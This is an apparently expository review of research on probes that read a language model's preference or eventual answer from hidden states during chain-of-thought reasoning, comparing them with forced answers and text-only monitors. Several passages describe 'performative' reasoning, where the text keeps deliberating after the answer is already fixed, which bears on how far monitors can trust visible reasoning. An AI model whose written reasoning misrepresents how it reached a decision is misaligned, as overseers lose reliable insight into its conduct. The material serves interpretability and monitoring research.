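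Other figures are consistent with this concern. In the basic condition, the readout gave the right sign for 99% of states with |δ| of at least 5, but those are the strong preferences. When the researchers used its output instead of δ to estimate when the model committed to an answer, the estimate was off by 5.2 tokens on average, about half the median lead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports an experiment on a related model. A probe identified the final answer 18% of the time, which is chance level, sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and 86% of the time one token before.

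Reporting the correlation separately for each line of the template would settle the matter.

### One readout for several formats

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a readout trained on one format works on another. They compared three ways of training: on the same condition as the test, on all three parity conditions pooled together, and on the two conditions other than the one tested. These are the layer-21 correlations:

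| Tested on | Same condition | All three pooled | Other two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| Changed prompt | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| Changed answer words | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

Pooled training barely hurts the readout's performance, but a readout that wasn't trained on the changed prompt does badly on it. The share of the variation it accounts for (the squared correlation) drops from about 90% to 20%. Among strong preferences, its sign is right 70% of the time instead of 99%. Anyone who trains a probe on one prompt and uses it on another should expect similar losses.

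The pooled readout is a single direction, with one set of weights, that works in all three conditions. This contradicts part of the researchers' interpretation. They infer that the formats share the information about δ but encode it in different coordinates, with no single direction that works for all of them. The transfer test shows instead that training on the other formats doesn't find this direction.

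The pooled result is also weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because a pooled readout can combine separate directions for different formats. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. In format A, the first equals δ and the second is always zero. In format B, the first is always zero and the second equals δ. The weights (1, 1) recover δ perfectly in both formats, but a readout trained on A alone would learn the weights (1, 0) and output zero for every state in B. With thousands of coordinates, a pooled readout can easily combine separate directions in this way. Partial transfer is better evidence of sharing, because correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 on unseen formats would be very unlikely if the formats had nothing in common.

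Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* for probes that separate true from false statements. Probes trained on factual, logical and other kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where a model changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. They conclude that probes can transfer poorly because training failed to find a general direction, even though one exists. The same could be true of readouts of δ that transfer poorly.

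Failures across prompts also occur in models other than Qwen3 and for quantities other than δ. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for the truth of simple statements, once on the statements alone and once with a question before each statement asking whether it was correct. For simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B, the two probe directions were nearly at right angles. But probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned, so rewording a prompt doesn't always matter as much as it did for δ.

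The transfer problem is partly a difference in scale and offset for the changed answer words. Shifting and stretching the output of a readout trained on the basic condition raised its accuracy on the sign of strong preferences from 82% to 94% for those words, but only from 72% to 78% for the changed prompt. The correlation for the changed prompt stayed at 0.448, because correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset.

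Zhang and colleagues also tried to align the hidden states, using a simple affine correction to match their overall distributions in the two formats. Transfer stayed poor, and some correlations turned negative. This rules out that the new format merely shifts and rescales the old coordinates in a way the correction would undo. It doesn't rule out a rotation, or a more complicated mapping learned from pairs of corresponding states, because matching the overall distributions doesn't show which state in one format corresponds to which state in the other. The researchers name several stronger methods but didn't test them.

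All of these transfers are between versions of the parity task, so they don't show whether a parity readout would work on the comparison task. That question is harder, and more relevant to anyone who wants a general-purpose monitor.

### Position, layers and other models

A response in a fixed template gets steadily closer to its verdict, so a readout might follow the position in the template instead of the preference. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to compress each hidden summary into two sets of eight numbers, $u$ and $v$. Training pushed $u$ to carry δ and $v$ to carry the position. New probes then measured how well each set predicted each quantity. The difference is what they call a role gap:

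$$\text{Gap}_\delta = \text{Perf}(u \to \delta) - \text{Perf}(v \to \delta)$$

A matching gap for position is the score of $v$ minus that of $u$. With the layer-21 summary and pooled training, $u$ predicted δ with a correlation of 0.939 in the basic condition and $v$ with 0.723, a gap of 0.22. The position gaps were larger, at 0.50 to 0.61 across the three parity conditions. They stayed positive over several random starting points and collapsed when the researchers shuffled the training labels, so the separation isn't an artefact of the network's design. The results varied more when the researchers trained on the basic condition alone.

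This is enough to reject the idea that the readout follows position alone, but that explanation was weak to begin with. Position can predict the size of the margin, since margins grow towards the end, but not the sign of δ when yes and no verdicts are about equally common. The 0.723 therefore suggests that $v$ kept a good deal of information about the answer. A stronger alternative explanation is that the readout picks up the total or the word "even" from the text already written. Separating $u$ from $v$ doesn't test this, because a code for "even" would count as information about δ and end up in $u$.

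The choice of layer 21 is less of a worry. A sweep over all 36 layers gave the best average correlations at layer 22 (0.902), followed by layers 21, 23 and 20 (0.897, 0.890 and 0.886). However, the sweep shows how well each layer's readout works, not what information it picks up. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, yet between layers 4 and 10 they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Repeating the transfer test at other layers would show whether something similar happens with δ.

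The basic findings also recur in other settings. Mean leads were 12.6 to 16.6 tokens with reworded parity prompts and 16.9 to 39.2 tokens on other tasks. Leads were also positive in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, and the readouts worked in those models. Two of them often began the last line with "line5:", which the parser rejected until the researchers relaxed it. However, all the models are small, and most of the settings still require the model to show its working before giving a verdict. Like the original template, these settings can't show how much of the lead comes before the text that reveals the answer. A free-form version loosened the format, but the parser could read fewer of its responses.

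### Scoring the bare answer word

The last check concerns the wording that δ compares. The previous section mentioned that δ from the full verdict line and δ from the bare answer word correlate closely but sometimes favour different answers. On the 942 states from the replication that Zhang and colleagues scored both ways, the rate of agreement depended on the condition:

| Condition | States | Same answer favoured |
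|---|---|---|
| Parity, basic | 250 | 100% |
| Parity, changed prompt | 250 | 88.8% |
| Parity, changed answer words | 250 | 92.0% |
| Comparison | 192 | 99.5% |

Neither version was clearly better at predicting the verdict. With the changed prompt, the full line predicted it correctly at 66.4% of the states and the bare word at 65.6%. The disagreements between them are therefore not simply errors of the cruder bare-word method.

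Mo and colleagues found much more disagreement in long reasoning when they asked for the model's current answer in two different wordings at the same point. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% of the time near the end. Across all points, both wordings gave correct answers about equally often. Mo and colleagues interpret the early answers as placeholders that the model gives because it is asked before it has settled on an answer. Similarly, when the model is unsettled, the sign of δ may depend on which ending the researcher chose to score.

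The prompt's instructions matter as well as its ending. When Kim and Kang varied the prompt around a fixed answer, changing the instruction shifted their comparison of confidence measures far more than moving the "Answer:" label did. The changed-prompt condition alters both the instructions and the labels, so we can't tell from it which change made the readout transfer so poorly.

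## Readouts of the eventual answer during ordinary reasoning

A researcher using a template knows in advance which lines will hold the total and the verdict, but an ordinary chain of thought has no fixed layout. It can run to thousands of tokens, go through each option in turn, change direction and repeat itself. Zhang and colleagues used probes to predict δ, the preference at each token. Most studies of ordinary chains of thought instead use probes to predict the eventual answer, so every point in a response has the same label. These studies examine how early an observer can predict that answer and what the observer needs to see.

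### Three ways to read an unfinished response

Boppana and colleagues compared three methods for predicting a model's eventual answer to multiple-choice questions with four options. Each method predicts the letter the model will choose from the beginning of its chain of thought.

The first instrument is a probe on the hidden states of one layer. An ordinary linear probe uses the state of a single token. The team mainly used an attention probe, which takes the states $h_1, \dots, h_t$ of all the tokens so far and averages them with learned weights:

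$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = g\Big(W \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b\Big)$$

Training sets the vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and the weights $W$, which turn the average into a score for each option. The team cut the training responses at random points so that the probe would work on text of any length.

Forced answering needs no training. The team inserted a few tokens that open an answer, then recorded the model's probabilities for the four letters. The method draws on every layer, and it also gives the model some extra computation, because the inserted tokens pass through the whole network before the model predicts the letter. The forced answer may therefore not have been present in any hidden state when the reasoning was cut off.

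The third instrument is a monitor, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that sees only the question and the text. It was told not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option. The monitor therefore measures only what can be learned from the text. An outsider could predict more, because someone who knows the subject can often guess a strong model's answer from the question alone.

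Forced answers can also differ from eventual ones. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, showed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model working on competition-style mathematics. At 90 points where the forced answer was correct, they inserted a sentence into the reasoning that claimed an error and named a wrong answer. Immediately afterwards, only 32.2% of forced answers were correct. When the model continued reasoning instead, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The difference between forced and eventual answers was much smaller without an inserted sentence. At 379 points where the forced answer was correct, letting the model continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average.

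### Recall questions and harder ones

Boppana and colleagues tested two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions, most of which require recall, came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

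On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

To put a number on this, the team plotted each instrument's accuracy against the position in the response, fitted a smooth curve, and averaged the difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other two. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over a response and the monitor's from 40% to 95%. With position running from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.12 and 0.55, so the gap is 0.43. These numbers are invented, but the real gap for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux was similar:

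| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers call reasoning with a large gap "performative", because the text still reads as deliberation when the answer is already predictable. For example, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2. The top answer changed around when the text mentioned the difference between the versions.

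A constant difference in accuracy doesn't affect the slope gap. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.012 means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same rate, but the probe may have been more accurate throughout. At the start of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answer or both matched the eventual answer on about 60% of questions. If each had matched at the chance rate of 25%, together they could have covered at most 50%, so at least one did better than chance. Some answers to hard questions were therefore predictable early too.

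The GPQA-Diamond probe was also at a disadvantage because the team had trained it on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over all positions, it was right 68% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux. Poor transfer might explain part of that drop, but it can't explain why forced answering, which involves no training, shows the same contrast between the two sets of questions. The final answer may also be undetermined at the start. These models sample their text at random, so if two attempts at a hard question often end in different answers, no measurement taken before the reasoning starts can predict both.

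The text gives some indication of the model's confidence, even on easy questions. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization were less than half as common in these responses as in the rest (0.020 against 0.045 per step). The link is weaker for individual steps. Whether a reconsideration came before or after a shift in the probe varied with the model, the questions and the window size.

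Other studies also find that predictability depends on the task. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained readouts on individual tokens from chains of thought in 12 tasks. On questions of knowledge and common sense, accuracy rose early. On a parity task, where the model goes through a list of digits and counts how often one of them occurs, the readout stayed at chance until the count was complete:

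| Readout taken after the model has processed | Probability of the eventual answer |
|---|---|
| Third-to-last digit | 0.51 |
| Second-to-last digit | 0.51 |
| Last digit | 0.97 |

These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on such tasks, and the results for the larger Qwen3-32B were nearly the same. Any single digit can reverse the parity, so a partial count doesn't help predict the result. The models also did little better than chance on this task when they had to answer without reasoning, so they probably had no early answer that a readout could detect.

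The answer can also become readable late on tasks other than counting. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes probes for a model's decision when it can also abstain. Their AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the level reached from the text alone, and was 0.976 at the end. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), forced answers were correct 14% of the time after two steps of reasoning and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full chain. These results suggest that a readout works early when the model can produce the answer within its layers, without writing anything down. How hard a task is for people is only a rough guide to whether the model can do this, since people find counting digits easy.

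### Larger models

If early readouts depend on what a model can do without writing, they should work better on more capable models. Boppana and colleagues found some support for this on MMLU-Redux, using four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over all positions, the best probe was right this often:

| Parameters | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 55% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 88% |

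For the 1.5B model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe was accurate almost from the start.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the four smaller models are versions of Qwen2.5 and differ from DeepSeek-R1 in other ways too. Many of the 14B and 32B probes also failed to learn, possibly because training was unstable. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent trend with size within the Qwen3 family. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the forced answer never changed was 59% for the 4B model, 51% for the 8B, 55% for the 14B and 68% for a 30B model. A range of sizes this narrow could easily hide a trend. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer frontier models solve much harder problems without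 written working. This is stronger evidence that early answers will become more common, although it comes from tests of behaviour and not from probes.

### Why one token was not enough

The attention probe reached 88% on DeepSeek-R1, but the best linear probe on a single token's state, trained on the same responses, reached 31.9%, barely above the 28% of an attention probe trained on random labels. Yet Zhang and colleagues recovered δ accurately from a single token. The two results are compatible because the probes' tasks differed in several ways.

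The main difference is probably the token's position. In Zhang and colleagues' template, every token is close to the line that settles the verdict. In a long chain of thought, a random token may belong to a definition, a digression or a discussion of an option the model will reject. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in every token's state. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight wherever they occur. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that each state contains compressed and filtered context from earlier tokens, so pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

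The targets also differ, since δ describes the preference at that token, while the eventual answer may be one the model hasn't reached yet. "Yes" means roughly the same thing across a set of parity questions, whereas option B is a different claim in every exam question. A hidden state might represent the content of the favoured option without representing its letter. As explained in the previous section, a readout of δ can have a high correlation by being accurate only near the verdict, while Boppana and colleagues average over the whole response.

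The linear probes' failure may also be partly due to how they were trained. The team chose the learning rate and other settings by testing attention probes, then used the same settings for the linear probes. The attention probes' accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on these settings, so a linear probe with its own settings might have done better than 31.9%.

Other studies show that a single token's state can be enough in some settings. Xu and colleagues used one token's state at a time and found early signals on MMLU questions, but their readout included a nonlinear step. Datta and colleagues used a plain linear probe on the last token of each sentence, but only to predict whether the current forced answer matched the eventual one, which is easier than identifying the answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on states from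 before the model generated anything to decode whether it would call an external tool. These results suggest that linear probes on single tokens work at a fixed position or for a simple target, but can't be relied on to identify the eventual answer from an arbitrary point in a long text.

The attention probe's advantage is harder to interpret because the probe uses hundreds or thousands of hidden states, including those of the question and of any conclusion the model has already written. Its success therefore doesn't show that any single state contains the answer. The probe might also respond to the option the model is about to mention. Han and colleagues found that probes did this in a synthetic task, but when they used an attention-based readout on MMLU questions, the final answer was the stronger signal.

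### Before the reasoning begins

The easiest place to use a single token is the end of the prompt, because every response has one and no reasoning precedes it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the hidden state at that colon. They grouped 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give and subtracted the average "no" state from the average "yes" state:

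$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and $w$. This difference-of-means probe is simpler than a trained one because the researchers only have to choose the layer. They shuffled the A and B labels between the two options so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

The table gives results for the four tasks. Accuracy is the average over the five models, and AUROC measures how well the probe predicted the model's answer.

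| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging sports statements | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

On the first two tasks, probes predicted the model's answer almost perfectly before it wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy. The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out their answers on that task during the chain of thought.

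That could plausibly explain the differences between tasks, but the gain from reasoning predicts the probe's success only roughly. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports statements as on logical deduction, yet the probes did far better on sports statements. Among the models tested on logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 percentage points) and also had the best probe. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its probe reached only 0.688. That model was right 62% of the time, so perhaps its answers were partly guesses that varied between samples, which no probe could have predicted.

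Sarfati and colleagues found early answers in a less artificial setting. Their model, trained to forecast news events, read a question with relevant articles and gave a short answer in its own words. They compared its answer when the reasoning section was left empty with its most common answer over ten attempts with reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two other sets. Guessing would almost never produce a match because the model had no list of options to choose from. Two attempts with reasoning can also differ from each other, so full agreement isn't a realistic standard.

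Reasoning raised the forecaster's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The model usually gave the correct answer little or no probability, so the problem was mostly a lack of information. Accuracy was about 56% on the third of questions where the forced probabilities were most concentrated and 13% on the third where they were most spread out. Reasoning helped mainly on the middle third. Having the model answer the most settled questions immediately saved 30–47% of the tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy.

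### When the answer stops changing

Instead of asking how early the answer is predictable on average, some studies locate the point in each response after which the forced answer stays the same. Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on 32% of the questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Those averages combine very different tasks, as the share of responses with no change at all shows:

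| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS 20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 19% | 10% |

So on the mathematics problems, the model usually didn't keep the answer it would have given at the start. These figures count every change, including brief flips that reversed within a few sentences. Some of the flips are noise, because the researchers sampled the forced answers at random. Requiring an answer to persist before counting it reduced the average number of changes for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from 3.6 to 0.6.

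Scalena and colleagues found that most of the rise in confidence happens in a single sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B's responses to mathematics problems, the largest single-sentence increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This increase usually came after 13–23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers conclude that model family affects the timing more than task difficulty does, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. The disagreement may arise because Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and such questions made answers on MMLU-Redux so predictable from the beginning.

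They also call the reasoning after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on a set of competition problems. Changing 20% of the numbers after the jump left the answer intact in 95% of cases. Changing half of them left it intact in 72%, so the later text could still affect the answer. For numbers before the jump, the figures were 61% and 27%, but in that test the researchers also removed the later text, where the model might have noticed the errors.

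Okcu and colleagues found a similar halfway point for GPT-OSS 20B in their grid world, where the preferred move typically settled after 49% of the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where they could identify when the text committed to a move, the forced choice had settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. The researchers describe the process as gradual. Averaging many sudden jumps at different positions would also produce a smooth curve, but the model changed its preferred move six times per decision on average before settling, which suggests more back-and-forth than a single decisive sentence would cause.

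These points are all easier to locate afterwards than to detect while the model is still writing. Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to recognize when the current answer was the final one. On mathematics problems with GPT-OSS 20B, stopping at the probe's first signal kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when their probe reached a set confidence. A 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, with 97% of the accuracy kept in both cases. The savings given at the beginning of this reference differ, presumably because they come from other thresholds.

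Stopping early saves tokens but does little for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even if someone who knew the correct answers stopped each response at its best point, accuracy would rise by only 1.8 percentage points for their 1.5B model and 2.5 for a 7B model.

### What the labels leave open

The labels in these experiments are the model's own answers, so a probe's score shows how well it predicts the output, but not how it relates to the truth. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly. If its errors were evenly divided between yes and no, a perfect detector of the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of only 0.77. The probe scored 0.997, so it must have predicted the model's answer on most of the questions the model got wrong. The researchers didn't train a probe to detect the correct answer,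 so the results don't show whether the same hidden states also contained it.

The probes' scores also do not show that the state behind a prediction produces the answer. Cox and colleagues tested that separately by steering. An early answer may be highly predictable and still depend on the text that follows. When they replaced the reasoning with a version containing a misleading mistake, each of the five models changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions tested, even though the probes had predicted the answers on this task almost perfectly.

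## Other explanations for a successful answer probe

A chain of thought that compares several options names most of them. Just before each name, the hidden state must contain the information the model needs to write it. An answer probe may detect the upcoming name, even if the model goes on to reject that option. A probe may also succeed because it has memorized its labels, or because the text so far reveals the answer.

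### The word about to be written

Han and colleagues tested whether a probe was detecting upcoming words by training two probes at the same position, one for the next candidate the model names and one for its final answer. In their synthetic task, DecisionDepth, the model follows short chains of rules to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the question, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features of the question don't identify the answer.

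Suppose the candidates are Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, and the answer is Dan. Before it first mentions Dan, the model writes "The second rule excludes Ben". A probe tested at the token just before "Ben" should output Dan if it has found a decision and Ben if it has found the upcoming word.

Both probes score each candidate $k$ with the same formula but have separately trained weights:

$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k)$$

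Here $x$ is the normalized hidden state at the test position and $a_k$ is a vector for the candidate, taken from the same layer of the same model. The matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each vector to four numbers, so the probe is small.

The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is never the final answer at these positions, so Han and colleagues hold that probe to the stricter standard of $1/(K-1)$, the success rate of a guess among the remaining candidates. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

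$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{next}) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

All the responses in this test ended in the correct answer. Chance levels are in brackets:

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
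| Qwen3.5-4B, ordering puzzles | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

The ordering puzzles, which come from a public benchmark, give weaker evidence. Only 61 responses had a suitable position before the first mention of the answer, so Han and colleagues also included positions after it.

A high score for the next mention is unsurprising at the last layer, because that layer's state determines the probabilities of the next token. The Qwen figures come from the last layer, but the pattern appears well before it. At layer 20 of 32, the probe recovered the next mention 90.6% of the time, while it recovered the final answer between 19.6% and 21.2% of the time at layers 20, 24 and 28.

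The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe had found a lasting decision, its accuracy should have stayed high after the model wrote the answer.

Low scores for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check this, the researchers planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state, and then retrained the probe. On DecisionDepth with Qwen, it found the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without planting. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind there, but on the ordering puzzles it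 missed the signal even at a tenth of full strength. The model may also represent its answer in some other direction, which the test doesn't cover.

Llama also may not have chosen an answer yet at the test positions. Without reasoning, it answered DecisionDepth questions at chance, so it had to work out the answer in its text, and the test positions come before it names that answer. The experiment shows that a candidate can be readable when the model hasn't chosen it, but not that upcoming words hide a decision the model has already made.

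Zhang and colleagues' parity template can't distinguish between the two explanations. The template's first answer-like word is "even" or "odd", which normally agrees with the verdict, so a probe that detects the upcoming word would also predict the verdict.

### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite order on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B, which reasoned at length before answering. Like Boppana and colleagues, they used attention probes that pool the hidden states of all the reasoning so far. They trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on 467 others, at every point where the model's next mention of an option letter came within 64 tokens and differed from the letter it eventually chose.

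At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat the best constant guess by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. At layer 31, the margins were 17 and 58 points. Before the model had mentioned any letter, the probe for the final answer still had a margin of 40 points. On the 242 questions with test positions both before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy rose from 73% before that mention to 90% after it.

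Simple copying doesn't explain the probe's success. Repeating the last letter mentioned would have beaten the constant guess by only 17.5 points. The probe also mostly matched the model's answer when that answer was wrong. However, a model's text can support an option by describing its content without using its letter, so a monitor that reads the text would have been a stronger comparison.

The margins don't measure how much information the hidden states contain about each target, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. Even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time. The next letter was also readable from the hidden states. At positions where it differed from the question's usual next letter, its probe was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the constant guess.

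The two experiments differed in model, task, prompt, reasoning mode, test positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these differences by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the attention probe. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer, by 36 points at layer 19, though the team wrote the rules for this analysis after an earlier training check had failed. If that result holds, Qwen3.5-4B shows both patterns, so the reversal doesn't require a change of model.

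On DecisionDepth, the comparison produced no usable results because the next-mention probes didn't train reliably. With Qwen3.5-4B, the training loss (the probe's error on its own training examples) fell for only 2 of 12 probes. With Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with. The team had decided in advance to discard the results if this happened.

These failures are not evidence that the hidden states lack the next mention. The small probe had recovered it from Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy on the same task, though at different positions and with the reasoning mode off. A probe that hasn't learned its training examples can't show what the states contain, and this also applies to the failed probes in Boppana and colleagues' comparison of model sizes.

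The reversal may depend on whether the model already has an answer. It can often answer an MMLU question from memory, but may need to write out the steps for DecisionDepth. This would fit the earlier finding that answers are readable early when a model can produce them without reasoning. Forcing the model to answer at Han and colleagues' test positions would check this explanation. If its forced answers were at chance just before "Ben", the final-answer probe would have had no preference to read.

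### Probes that learn the labels themselves

A probe with enough adjustable weights can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe on those. The random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

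| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real tags, but it was much better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

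Control tasks may overstate how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it did little learning of its own. The random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the hidden states contain, so some of the success may come from the states. A probe that learns the task by itself should succeed with any representations.

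Memorizing words works in tagging because the same words occur in training and testing. Answer probes shouldn't be tested on questions from their training data, but other things recur, such as positions in a response. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state from a chain of thought would produce the correct answer when inserted into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They also ran control tasks, which are useful here because late states may produce the correct answer more often than early ones, and a probe could then get part of its score from position alone. Zhang and colleagues' position test addresses the same shortcut in templates.

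Han and colleagues tested the effect of probe capacity directly. They trained four probes of increasing size, up to 6.3 million parameters, to predict the final answer on DecisionDepth from hidden states recorded before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96% because the larger probes memorized more of them, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, around chance.

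Their work also shows why the baseline should sometimes be the shuffled score rather than theoretical chance. In another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a next-option probe trained on shuffled labels was right 42.6% of the time, compared with a third for an even guess. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others. The researchers didn't count this experiment as support for their main result.

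### What the text already gives away

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a predictor that reads the same text may do as well as a probe. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* with 2,000 stories by four models. Their probes predicted whether coming events would change a character, a relationship or the outside world. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but clearly beat both of the main text-based predictors only for the next event. A better text-based predictor might have matched the probes there too. If a text-based predictor matches an answer probe, the probe's accuracy does not show that the model has worked out more than the text reveals.

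Labels can also coincide with the format of the question. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that identified the type of reasoning a question called for with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the paper removed whatever it could attribute to the question's source, its number of options and the length of the response. If each type of reasoning had its own dataset, removing the effect of the source would also remove the effect of the type, so the drop doesn't show that the model ignores the type. But the original accuracy isn't evidence that the model recognizes the type either.

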